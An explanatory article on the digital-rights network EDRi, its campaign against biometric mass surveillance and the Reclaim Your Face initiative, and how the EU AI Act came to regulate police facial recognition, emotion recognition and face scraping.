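# European Digital Rights (EDRi): campaigning on the AI Act and biometric surveillance

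## EDRi and its case for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, 2002 to 2020

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of non-profit organisations that defend privacy, data protection and free expression online. Its Brussels office lobbies European Union institutions. Since 2020 EDRi has campaigned for an EU ban on what it calls biometric mass surveillance, meaning the use of people's faces, gait or other bodily features to watch them in public without specific suspicion. Much of that campaign took place while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024.

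### The network and its office

Ten non-profits from seven countries founded EDRi in Berlin in June 2002, as they realised how much internet law originated in Brussels. The founding board members came from the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club and the French group Imaginons un Réseau Internet Solidaire. In vpnMentor's *Interview with Joe McNamee*, the former executive director recalled that he set up the Brussels office in 2009. EDRi's early campaigns concerned airline passenger records, the compulsory storage of communications data, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which the European Parliament rejected in 2012.

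EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 full members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers. The members include international groups such as Access Now and Privacy International, and national ones such as Homo Digitalis in Greece and IT-Pol in Denmark. According to EDRi's *Our Network*, applicants for membership need recommendations from two existing members and must have the defence of rights in information technology among their goals. The Brussels office, which had 19 full-time staff and one part-timer at the end of 2025, coordinates positions and leads EU lobbying, while members do most of the litigation and national campaigning. The members' general assembly adopts the strategy and appointed the current executive director, Amber Sinha, who took over in December 2025 after Claire Fernandez's seven years in the post. Andrej Petrovski of Serbia's SHARE Foundation is president of the board.

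EDRi reported income of €2.47 million for 2025. Sixteen foundations supplied 72% of it, with the largest grants from the Network of European Foundations (€240,000), Aspiration (about €226,000) and Stiftung Mercator (about €193,000). Companies gave 17%, and the network's own fees brought in 5%. EDRi's published fundraising policy caps corporate donations at 30% of the yearly budget and any single corporate donation at 7.5% of the previous year's income. Vodafone Germany gave €250,000 in 2025, about a tenth of that year's income. As worded, the policy allows a gift of that size only if the previous year's income was at least €3.3 million.

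### EU lawmaking and the existing rules

An EU law normally starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each settle a position on it. Negotiators from Parliament and Council then meet the Commission in closed talks called trilogues, and the compromise becomes law once Parliament and Council both adopt it. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a result and leaves each state to write the national law that achieves it.

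Two EU laws from 2016 already covered biometric data when EDRi began its campaign. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most use of personal data by companies and public bodies. Its Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person, with exceptions that include explicit consent and a substantial public interest with a basis in law. The Law Enforcement Directive covers police work, and its Article 10 permits biometric processing where it is "strictly necessary", subject to safeguards and, usually, authorisation in EU or national law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, later interpreted "strictly necessary" to mean indispensable. EDRi (2022) welcomed this interpretation because it excludes general or systematic processing.

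### How live face matching works

Before a deployment, police compile a watchlist of images, which can include custody photographs and pictures from public sources. A camera at the site films the people passing. Software detects each face, extracts its features and converts them into a template, a numerical description that a computer can compare with the templates on the watchlist. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group that opposes the technology, explains that the software then generates a score for how similar two faces are. If the score passes a threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two images and decides whether to stop the person. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people who are on the list.

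Unlocking a phone, by contrast, compares one face with one stored template, which the owner chose to enrol, to check whether they match. Engineers call this "verification", or one-to-one matching. They use "identification", or one-to-many matching, for searching a database for a match. EDRi suggested describing live matching in public places as many-to-many, because the system compares every passer-by with the whole watchlist, even if the list has only two names on it.

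Retrospective identification uses the same kind of comparison as live matching, but on recorded footage. Police may start from one image of an unknown suspect, or compare a whole archive of video with a database. Such a search cannot lead to a stop on the spot, but it can link recordings from many places and dates, so EDRi considered it in some cases more dangerous than live matching, particularly for journalists, political dissidents and people seeking healthcare.

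### The May 2020 paper

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on artificial intelligence for public consultation. It proposed treating facial recognition as "high risk", which would have made checks on the technology compulsory. EDRi, then a network of 44 organisations, replied on 13 May by demanding a ban on biometric mass surveillance. In *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020) wrote that the Commission should no more "risk-assess" such surveillance than it would genocide or torture.

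EDRi's explainer *Biometric Mass Surveillance* (December 2020) took its idea of mass surveillance from the Council of Europe, as any monitoring that does not target a specific individual. It set out three elements: someone collects, processes or stores sensitive biometric data indiscriminately or with arbitrary targeting; the activity is on a large scale; and passers-by have no knowledge of it or control over it. The definition covers schools, councils and shops as well as police, and online spaces as well as streets, but not phone unlocking.

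To show the urgency, Jakubowska and Naranjo stated that at least 15 European countries had experimented with such technology in public spaces. Twelve were EU members; the others were Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which had left the EU in January 2020. The paper lists the countries in a footnote without documenting each deployment, so the number shows how widely trials had spread but little about their size. The list also omits Belgium, although EDRi later cited the Belgian police's unlawful use of live facial recognition at Brussels airport in 2019. Public information was scarce, as the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had complained, and one of EDRi's demands was that governments disclose what they were doing.

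EDRi's most detailed example came from two high schools in Marseille and Nice, where the regional authority wanted to use facial recognition to control entry. The French data protection authority objected that identity badges would be enough, and a court in Marseille ruled against the scheme in 2020, finding that pupils could not freely consent to a request from the authority in charge of their school. iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that tested automated lie detection on people seeking to enter the EU, fits the definition of mass surveillance less well. EDRi conceded that the project did not scan passers-by indiscriminately, but still classed it as mass surveillance because it was not aimed at particular suspects.

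They called on member states to halt all biometric processing that could amount to mass surveillance in public spaces, disclose existing and planned systems, and drop legislation that would establish more. They called on the Commission to stop funding research that could contribute to such surveillance, review the EU's own biometric laws, and bring about an "immediate and indefinite ban", if necessary by taking governments to court. Their demands would still allow targeted identity checks under clear laws.

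The legal argument rests on Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. A limit on a right must have a basis in law, serve a recognised public aim, be necessary and proportionate to that aim, and respect the essence of the right, a core that no aim can override. Jakubowska and Naranjo argued that untargeted scanning is neither necessary nor proportionate, because it is never the least intrusive means available and most of the people it burdens have no link to any crime. They based their argument about the essence of the right on two judgments about communications. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), a case named after a group now in the EDRi network, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law on the storage of communications data that covered the whole population without distinction. In *Schrems* (2015), the court held that generalised access by authorities to the content of communications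 compromises the essence of the right to private life. Jakubowska and Naranjo concluded that constant, indiscriminate scanning of faces does the same.

That last step is open to dispute. Neither judgment concerned faces in public places, and in *Digital Rights Ireland* the court found the essence of privacy intact because the law did not cover the content of messages, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. A defender of live matching can answer that a momentary comparison, with deletion when nothing matches, is a much smaller intrusion than months of stored telephone records. EDRi later pointed to the European Data Protection Board's view that the processing interferes with rights even if the system deletes the template at once. That establishes an interference but not how serious it is, and proportionality depends on the seriousness. The conclusion also depends partly on the definition.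 If scanning a crowd counts as mass surveillance however short the watchlist, and mass surveillance is always unlawful, then no safeguard could make a deployment lawful.

Jakubowska and Naranjo gave practical reasons for a new ban even if the practice was already illegal. Governments had left their data protection authorities short of money and political support, so unlawful systems went up and stayed up until somebody challenged them. The boundary between the two data protection laws was also unclear in places. Police who scan a football crowd for known offenders, for example, also capture everyone else in it, and Jakubowska and Naranjo could not say with confidence which rules applied to whom. They also feared that authorities would stretch exceptions for the public interest. Another reason is that Article 10 lets national law authorise strictly necessary processing, so a government that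 wants live facial recognition can legislate for it and defend the necessity in court. An express EU prohibition would remove that option and spare opponents fighting each system separately.

### Accuracy and the police case

Jakubowska and Naranjo also argued that police could not show that the technology was necessary, while pilots were producing extremely high error rates. Independent researchers Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six deployments in one such pilot for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*. The system produced 42 matches that they could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one. Critics of facial recognition cited a 19% success rate, which is eight out of 42. If the four people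 lost in the crowd had all been correct matches, the rate would have been 29%. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the Metropolitan Police attacked the findings.

Those results are out of date. Between September 2024 and September 2025 the same force made 962 arrests through live facial recognition, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Over the same period it scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, or 0.0003% of faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. That percentage is a share of faces, so it can't be compared with the earlier 19%, which is a share of alerts. If each arrest followed a correct alert, the comparable figure is about 99% of alerts correct. Sussex Police counted 61 alerts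 from 180,000 faces, all of them correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. These are the forces' own figures, and they leave out the wanted people the cameras missed.

Even with a low error rate per face, a system's alerts can be unreliable if few passers-by are on the watchlist. Suppose a fraction *p* of passers-by is on the watchlist, and the system recognises a share *h* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else. The proportion of alerts that are correct is then *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*), which falls towards zero as wanted people become rare. Neglecting this is the base-rate fallacy, which EDRi asked the data protection board to address in its guidance. For example, by June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned 330,000 faces at London railway stations, with one false alert and no correct ones,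 as Big Brother Watch (2026) reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, even though its error rate per face was the same as the Metropolitan Police's. The trial ended without an arrest after more than half a million faces had been scanned, according to *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026).

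Racial bias remains a concern. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved black people, a number the force called too small to be statistically significant. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested a police system with 400 volunteers in a crowd of about 130,000. According to EU Law Analysis (2025), the laboratory found no ethnic disparity at thresholds of 0.64 or higher, but the system performed poorly on black faces at 0.58 and below. Pete Fussey, co-author of the 2019 study, objected that the sample was too small to support the conclusion.

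Police defend live facial recognition on its results and legality as well as its accuracy. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, credited the technology with more than 2,100 arrests, including people wanted for rape and child sexual offences, and took the court's ruling as confirmation that the force was acting lawfully. The ruling does not bind EU courts, but it is evidence against the idea that every deployment must fail a test of legality. The arrests also make it harder to defend EDRi's claim that a less intrusive method always exists. A badge was an obvious alternative at a school gate, but it is harder to say how else police would have found the same people in London, although arrest totals alone do not show that they could not have. In Croydon, south London, a six-month pilot with fixed cameras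 led to 173 arrests, and the force reported a 10.5% fall in crime on the year before, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. A before-and-after comparison in one district cannot separate the effect of the cameras from other causes.

With accuracy this high, EDRi's argument from error rates loses most of its force where wanted people are common enough, though not at the railway stations. High accuracy does not answer its objections to what police do with correct matches. Jakubowska and Naranjo had already argued that "if it is 100% accurate, it can be even worse", because a system that recognises everyone equally well is a better tool for singling out particular groups. Whoever compiles the watchlist and chooses the location decides who is scrutinised. Fussey and Murray found that London's watchlists relied on an ambiguous notion of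 "wanted" and sometimes on outdated records. Officers stopped people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for lesser ones. The researchers also noted that avoiding the cameras to protect one's privacy may look suspicious to police.

The objection to scanning everyone also still applies, because better software does not reduce the number of people scanned. According to figures in South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, or about three for every 10,000 faces. Whether that is proportionate depends largely on how much a scan harms the other 9,997. EDRi argues that people who expect to be identified will stay away from protests, meetings and places of worship. Jakubowska and Naranjo based this on a 1983 judgment of the German Constitutional Court, which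 reasoned that citizens who expect the state to record their attendance at a meeting may decide not to go. They offered no measurements of how people behave near the cameras, and the police figures on arrests and false alerts do not measure this either.

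## The Reclaim Your Face campaign and the AI Act negotiations, 2020 to 2023

EDRi took its demand for a ban to the public on 12 November 2020, when 12 groups from its network launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign. Some of these groups were already fighting local systems. In *Campaign “Reclaim Your Face” calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020), the founders reported that the Italian group Hermes Center had helped expose a facial recognition system in Como, and that Italy's data protection authority then asked the city to switch it off. In Belgrade, SHARE Foundation was asking residents to photograph and map smart cameras. More than 10,000 people signed up to support the campaign within two weeks. But EDRi acknowledged in *10,000 people demand a ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2020) that Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, had recently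 said the EU needed no additional rules on biometrics.

### The citizens' initiative

The campaign's next step was a European Citizens' Initiative (ECI), the EU's official form of petition. If an initiative collects one million verified signatures, with a minimum number in each of at least seven countries, the Commission must meet the organisers and publish a formal response, but it does not have to propose a law. The Commission registered this initiative on 7 January 2021 because it considered the request legally admissible. It had not yet analysed the substance, according to EU Reporter's *European Citizens' Initiative*.

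In *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, Reclaim Your Face repeated EDRi's demand for an explicit ban and said it should cover trials as well as permanent systems. The organisers also wanted authorities to notify their data protection regulator before using any such technology.

Signature collection opened on 17 February 2021 and was due to last a year, but the Commission extended it to 1 August 2022 because of the pandemic. The news agency Pressenza reported a final count of 78,092, less than 8% of the target. Almost 30,000 of the signatories were German. More than 43,500 people had signed by 1 April 2021, about 1,000 a day, but the rate fell to about 70 a day over the following sixteen months. The coalition meanwhile grew to 76 organisations in 20 member states, including a football supporters' association, a Roma and Sinti rights group and the trade union federation UNI Europa.

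EDRi said that its refusal to buy targeted advertising on social media made signatures considerably harder to collect. Platforms target these advertisements with the data they hold about people, so EDRi would have been paying for the kind of tracking it opposes. Reclaim Your Face's closing statement, *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), said that only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached a million signatures, and that all six had used targeted advertising. It gave no source for the claim about advertising. EDRi's earlier guide for supporters, *Who, What, Why?*, said only that most other initiatives advertised this way. If most did, advertising was far from sufficient, since 84 of the 90 had not reached a million.

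Other obstacles probably mattered too. The pandemic kept volunteers off the streets for much of the period. Signing required a personal identification number in 18 member states and a full address and date of birth in the other nine, which is a lot to ask of people who worry about surveillance. The campaign also had little money, declaring about €46,800 in funding for the initiative, all but €2,000 of it from EDRi.

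The initiative did not collect enough signatures to require a response from the Commission. Reclaim Your Face nevertheless quoted an unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, who called it the "most politically powerful ECI ever". With so few signatures, the evidence for that claim has to come from what the campaign achieved in individual countries and in the AI Act.

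### National cases

The complaints against Clearview AI are the most direct link between the campaign and an outcome. Clearview, an American company, built a facial recognition database by scraping people's pictures from websites. In May 2021 four groups, noyb, Privacy International, Hermes Center and Homo Digitalis, complained to regulators in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom. The Italian authority fined the company €20 million in March 2022 and ordered it to erase its data on people in Italy. The complainants in Italy included Riccardo Coluccini, one of the two official representatives of the citizens' initiative. In July 2022 the Greek authority also fined Clearview €20 million, after Homo Digitalis complained on behalf of one of its members, Marina Zacharopoulou.

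Regulators imposed these fines under the GDPR, which also shows that existing law could be used against at least one of the practices EDRi opposed. Como's experience, however, supported EDRi's argument that challenging systems one at a time was not enough. According to one of EDRi's open letters, Turin introduced the same use of the technology after Como switched its system off.

Authorities in Karlsruhe, Germany, planned a video system that would analyse the behaviour of passers-by and flag anything conspicuous. The local chapter of the Chaos Computer Club complained, and the authorities dropped the plan in May 2021. Reclaim Your Face reported these events but included no statement from the city about its reasons.

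In September 2021 the Serbian government withdrew a bill that would have legalised large-scale biometric video surveillance. SHARE Foundation had been campaigning against Belgrade's cameras for two and a half years, starting well before Reclaim Your Face existed. The coalition attributed the withdrawal to international pressure as well as to SHARE's work. The Portuguese government also withdrew a video surveillance bill after the digital rights group D3 led opposition to it and EDRi wrote to the main parties.

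The link between the campaign and its claimed wins is weakest in Italy. In April 2021 the data protection authority rejected SARI Real Time, a live facial recognition system that the police had acquired. Reclaim Your Face also credited the authority with a moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces, but the Italian parliament enacted it, in December 2021, with an exception for police uses that the authority approved. Hermes Center's work on Como may have helped draw attention to the issue, but the coalition described no action of its own that led to either decision. The coalition also listed as a win a €200,000 fine on Bocconi University in Milan over software that monitored students during exams, again without explaining its part.

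### Open letters and the Commission's proposal

While collecting signatures, EDRi was lobbying over the AI Act, which the Commission was still drafting. On 12 January 2021 about 60 organisations signed a letter coordinated by EDRi, *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021). The red lines were outright bans on some uses of AI, including biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing, whereas the Commission had so far talked mainly of safeguards. In March, 116 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote to the Commission in support of the letter, as EDRi reported in *116 MEPs agree* (2021). One of the organisers was Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who later became one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, assured MEPs on 29 March that applications incompatible with fundamental rights would face stronger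 measures than the rules for high-risk systems.

EDRi coordinated another letter on 1 April, which Statewatch's *To protect fundamental rights, a ban on biometric mass surveillance is needed* (2021) reproduces in full. Its 52 signatory organisations asked for a ban without exceptions. On 13 April, the press obtained a Commission draft dating from January. According to EPIC (2021), an American privacy group, the draft would have required prior authorisation for remote biometric identification (RBI) but not banned it. The draft also exempted public authorities that used AI for indiscriminate surveillance to protect public security. 61 MEPs protested in two letters over the next three days, as Reclaim Your Face reported in *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021).

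The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April, contained a partial ban. It would bar police from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces except to search for particular victims of crime (including missing children), respond to a terrorist threat, or find suspects in serious crimes. Each use would need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, limits on time and place, and a basis in national law. In a letter to the German MEP Patrick Breyer, von der Leyen (2021) accepted that unconditional use could make people feel constantly watched and deter them from assembling. She defended the exceptions by arguing that the technology could greatly help in finding a missing child or stopping an imminent attack.

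*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that the ban still allowed European companies to sell prohibited systems to governments abroad, and police to identify protesters from recorded footage. The ban also did not cover uses outside law enforcement, such as crowd control, which remained subject to the GDPR. EDRi called the proposal both a move in the right direction and a missed opportunity.

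Two official bodies soon asked for much more. In a joint opinion announced on 21 June 2021 in *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. The ban would cover faces, gait, voices and keystrokes, in shops and stadiums as well as on the street. Their leaders, Andrea Jelinek and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that RBI in such places "means the end of anonymity", Computer Weekly reported. In October, Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public.

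On 30 November 2021 EDRi and its allies published their main joint statement on the Act. Nine organisations drafted it, including the European Disability Forum and PICUM, which works on behalf of undocumented migrants. The statement's text gives 114 signatories, while EDRi's announcement, *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), gives EDRi and 119 others. The counts may differ because some signatories joined late.

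The coalition asked lawmakers to ban everyone from using remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, and to ban emotion recognition, systems that predict crime, and the profiling of migrants. Under its proposals, deployers of high-risk systems would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, publish the result and register their use of the system in a public database. People affected by a system would gain a right to an explanation and access to a court. The coalition also made demands on accessibility for disabled people and reporting on energy consumption and emissions. By this stage it was trying to rewrite much of the Act, not only the rules on biometric surveillance.

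### Parliament and the governments

In May 2022, 53 organisations asked MEPs to extend the Commission's ban to private actors and retrospective identification, and to delete its exceptions. National members of the coalition met MEPs the same month. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who led the negotiations alongside Benifei, then promised to table amendments for a wider ban.

In December 2022, the governments in the Council adopted a position that kept the Commission's ban but widened the exceptions. Police could also use real-time RBI to respond to threats to critical infrastructure or people's health, and to investigate any offence carrying a sentence of at least five years. Border control areas would no longer count as publicly accessible spaces. In June 2023, Parliament voted for a full ban on real-time RBI. It allowed retrospective identification only for serious crimes and with judicial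 approval, according to Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*. Parliament's position gave the campaign almost everything it had asked for in May 2022.

The governments' reasons are known mainly from leaked minutes of ambassadors' meetings. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann analysed more than 100 documents from these talks for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (2025). Many of the arguments concerned security. France's representative said in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence from the Act "must be maintained at all costs", and at least eight other governments later supported the French position. A year later, France argued for letting police use visible signs of belief or opinion, such as a badge, to search for people who were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Greece's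 ambassador demanded an exclusion for prisons and border areas.

Denmark objected on grounds of proportionality, saying that a ban should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. France warned that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the Act did not permit wider use. EDRi held that untargeted scanning is always disproportionate, which left little room for compromise with governments that saw it as a policing tool to be used under certain conditions.

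EDRi's coalition kept campaigning. In July 2023, 150 organisations signed a statement, and in September more than 100 called for limits on AI in policing and border control. The final talks began on 6 December. Spain, which held the Council's presidency, wanted a deal before the 2024 European elections. An official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators started on the prohibitions only at six in the morning, after a night of talks. They reached agreement after 37 hours, according to Truthout's *EU's AI Act Falls Short*. Parliament gave up its full ban on real-time RBI, and the deal returned to the April 2021 structure of a ban on police use with exceptions.

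### How much influence EDRi had

Reclaim Your Face claimed a large share of the credit. It wrote of the April 2021 proposal that "we managed to include in the draft a mention of a ban", and it listed the data protection bodies' joint call and Parliament's resolution among its successes.

The timing partly supports the claim about the proposal. In November 2020 Vestager saw no need for new rules, and the draft from January 2021 did not ban RBI, but by April the Commission was proposing to restrict it. In between, 116 MEPs explicitly endorsed EDRi's letter. Their endorsement is good evidence that EDRi reached lawmakers, but not that its letter caused the change. The protests by 61 MEPs in mid-April probably came too late to affect the proposal, which the Commission published within a week. Von der Leyen also told Breyer that the leaked text did not reflect the Commission's final position.

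The Commission had considered a ban before the campaign existed. A draft of its White Paper, leaked in January 2020, included the option of prohibiting facial recognition in public spaces for three to five years while officials worked out how to assess the risks. According to Techdirt's *Leaked Document Suggests Possible Facial Recognition Ban In Europe*, this was one of five options and not a favoured one. The Commission dropped it within weeks, as Biometric Update's *EU no longer considering facial recognition ban in public spaces* reported. EDRi did not introduce the idea, but it may have helped to revive it. The abandoned ban was temporary but, unlike the ban proposed in 2021, it covered private companies.

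Other organisations also wanted restrictions. More than 100 had called for a moratorium in autumn 2019, according to EPIC's *EU Leaders to Consider Ban on Face Surveillance* (2020). Amnesty International ran the Ban the Scan campaign, and the Greens/EFA group in Parliament also wanted a ban. In *Commission proposal on AI good first step*, Greens/EFA cited a YouGov poll in ten EU countries in which 55% of those with an opinion opposed facial recognition in public spaces. The European Data Protection Supervisor had called for a halt to automated recognition before the citizens' initiative began, and its organisers quoted that call in their petition. The joint opinion of June 2021 is therefore weak evidence of EDRi's influence, because the Supervisor, one of the two bodies that issued it, already held much the same view.

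The petition probably added little. EDRi had told supporters that signatures from each country would help win over undecided MEPs and governments, but it collected only about 48,000 in the 26 member states other than Germany. Its letters and meetings were more effective, judging by how closely Parliament's 2023 position followed the coalition's demands. But Benifei had backed red lines before the proposal appeared, so some of the MEPs EDRi lobbied needed little persuading.

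The fundamental rights impact assessment is better evidence of influence. The Commission's proposal did not require one, the coalition demanded it in November 2021, and the December 2023 deal included it. The European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* records that AlgorithmWatch credited civil society advocacy, but AlgorithmWatch had helped to draft the demand. The prize for AI policy leadership that EDRi received in May 2024 also calls for caution, because it came from the European branch of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, another signatory of the 2021 statement.

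Academic work on the Act supports a modest estimate of EDRi's influence. *Beyond Code* (2024), a research project published by the Graduate Institute in Geneva, found that civil society organisations had limited access to decision-making and struggled against the private sector's dominant influence, but could still shape the agenda through advocacy and public pressure. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) compared submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation with the final Act and found that disagreements followed shared beliefs, which cut across industry and civil society. If so, EDRi's effect is hard to separate from that of the regulators, MEPs and other groups who wanted the same thing.

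## The AI Act as adopted in 2024 and EDRi's verdict

Parliament approved the final AI Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council followed on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply later, and an amending law has since postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

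### Live identification by police

In the final text from the Council of the EU, Article 5 of the Act prohibits the use of real-time RBI for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. These include streets, shops and stadiums, whoever owns them, but not border control areas or websites. Identification still counts as real-time after a short delay, so police cannot avoid the ban by holding footage for a few minutes. The ban covers only use, so companies may still develop and sell the systems.

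Police may use the technology where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable;
- to locate or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, such as murder, rape, drug trafficking or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

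Police can use these exceptions only if their member state passes a law allowing it, and each state may adopt all, some or none of them. Police must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must be satisfied that the use is proportionate and strictly limited in time, place and the people sought. In an urgent case, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

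For live identification, these rules replace the "strictly necessary" test in Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive, so a government can now legislate only within the three exceptions. The ban does not bind police in Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU police cooperation, and Ireland has a partial exemption.

### Recorded footage, emotions and scraped faces

The Act permits post RBI and classes it as high-risk. Article 26(10), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets the main conditions for police. They apply to searches for a person suspected or convicted of any criminal offence, however minor. Police need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review, but they can request it up to 48 hours late. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable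 facts directly linked to the offence. Police may not use post RBI in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of crime or a missing person. Recital 95, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, adds that searches should use "a closed data set of legally acquired video footage", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 95*.

Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Police and border authorities may still use it. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines allow AI to detect a smile but count concluding that the person is happy as emotion recognition, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. In a joint statement summarised in AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation*, EDRi and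 its partners had asked the Commission to clarify that "aggression detection" does not qualify as a safety tool.

The Act also bans biometric categorisation systems, which sort individuals by their bodily features, when they are used to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits gender, health and disability. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired images, or the categorisation of biometric data in law enforcement. EDRi and its partners read the whole exception as limited to law enforcement, but recital 30 mentions policing only as an example.

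The Act bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage, with no exception for police. Regulators had already fined Clearview AI for this practice. Biometric Update reported that the guidelines still allow a search for images of a specific criminal. The coalition had warned that police might then collect the faces of bystanders in the same footage. It also feared that companies could escape the ban by claiming to store links to pictures instead of the pictures.

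### A robbery suspect in a crowd

Suppose police have a photograph of a man suspected of robbery and believe he will attend an open-air concert. To look for him with live facial recognition, they need a national law that authorises the technology for this offence. Annex II lists only organised or armed robbery, so if he acted alone and unarmed, no court can authorise the search. If he was armed, police must give the court objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary, and confine it to the concert. When the system produces a match, two trained people must separately confirm it, unless EU or national law treats that as disproportionate for police work. Officers may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on the man based solely on the match. They must also notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the national body that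 enforces the Act, of the search.

If police use live facial recognition to look for one man at a concert, the cameras still scan everyone there. EDRi therefore argues that a search of a public space can never be "targeted", and points out that the Italian data protection authority took the same view. A court is unlikely to accept this reading of the Act, because live identification always involves scanning passers-by, so the three exceptions would permit nothing. EDRi has a better argument from Article 5(2), which allows the technology only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". Under that wording, police could search for the man but could not scan the crowd to see who turned up. According to Biometric Update, the guidelines also rule out placing cameras at a busy festival to locate potential criminals.

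Now suppose that police collect recordings of the concert the next day. The ban no longer applies, and it does not matter whether the robber was armed. If they know who he is and search the recordings for him, they need authorisation within 48 hours. If they do not know who he is and compare his picture with custody photographs to identify him, they do not need authorisation. In either case they must document the search in the police file and include it in annual reports. The Act does not specify how long police must wait before a search counts as retrospective. EDRi and its partners asked for at least 24 hours.

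If a security service runs the same cameras exclusively for national security purposes, none of these rules apply, so it needs no authorisation, impact assessment or registration under the Act, whether it searches live or afterwards. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still limit what it can do. A robbery alone would hardly justify the exemption, so the service would need another purpose, such as stopping the man from financing a terrorist attack. If it were only helping police solve the robbery, the search would count as law enforcement under recital 24 and the Act would apply.

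### The verdict of April 2024

On 3 April 2024, before the Council's final vote, EDRi and eight other organisations compared the text with their demands in a joint analysis, AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). They welcomed the partial bans as a signal that the EU was prepared to outlaw some uses of AI. They also welcomed accessibility requirements for high-risk systems, a right to complain and a public database of high-risk systems. They said they had persuaded lawmakers to require impact assessments and to make public authorities register the high-risk systems they deploy.

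They doubted that the impact assessments would prevent harm. Deployers must list the risks to people and say what they will do if those risks occur, but they have no explicit duty to judge whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them. Deployers also do not have to consult the people affected. Police and migration authorities register their systems in a non-public part of the database, so outsiders may not learn that a system exists. Private companies that deploy high-risk systems do not have to register their use.

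The coalition pointed out that the high-risk list omits tools that forecast migration, and that large EU migration databases have until 2030 to comply. Its claim that none of the bans meaningfully apply to migration goes too far, because migration authorities may not scrape facial images indiscriminately or use biometric data to infer someone's race or religion. The claim is fairer about live identification, since border control areas fall outside the ban, and about emotion recognition, which border authorities may use.

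The coalition complained that European companies can still sell prohibited systems abroad. They can do so because most of the bans cover placing a system on the market, which the Act defines as the EU market. The coalition later asked the Commission to interpret the ban on real-time RBI as covering development for export, but there is little support for that in the wording, which prohibits only use.

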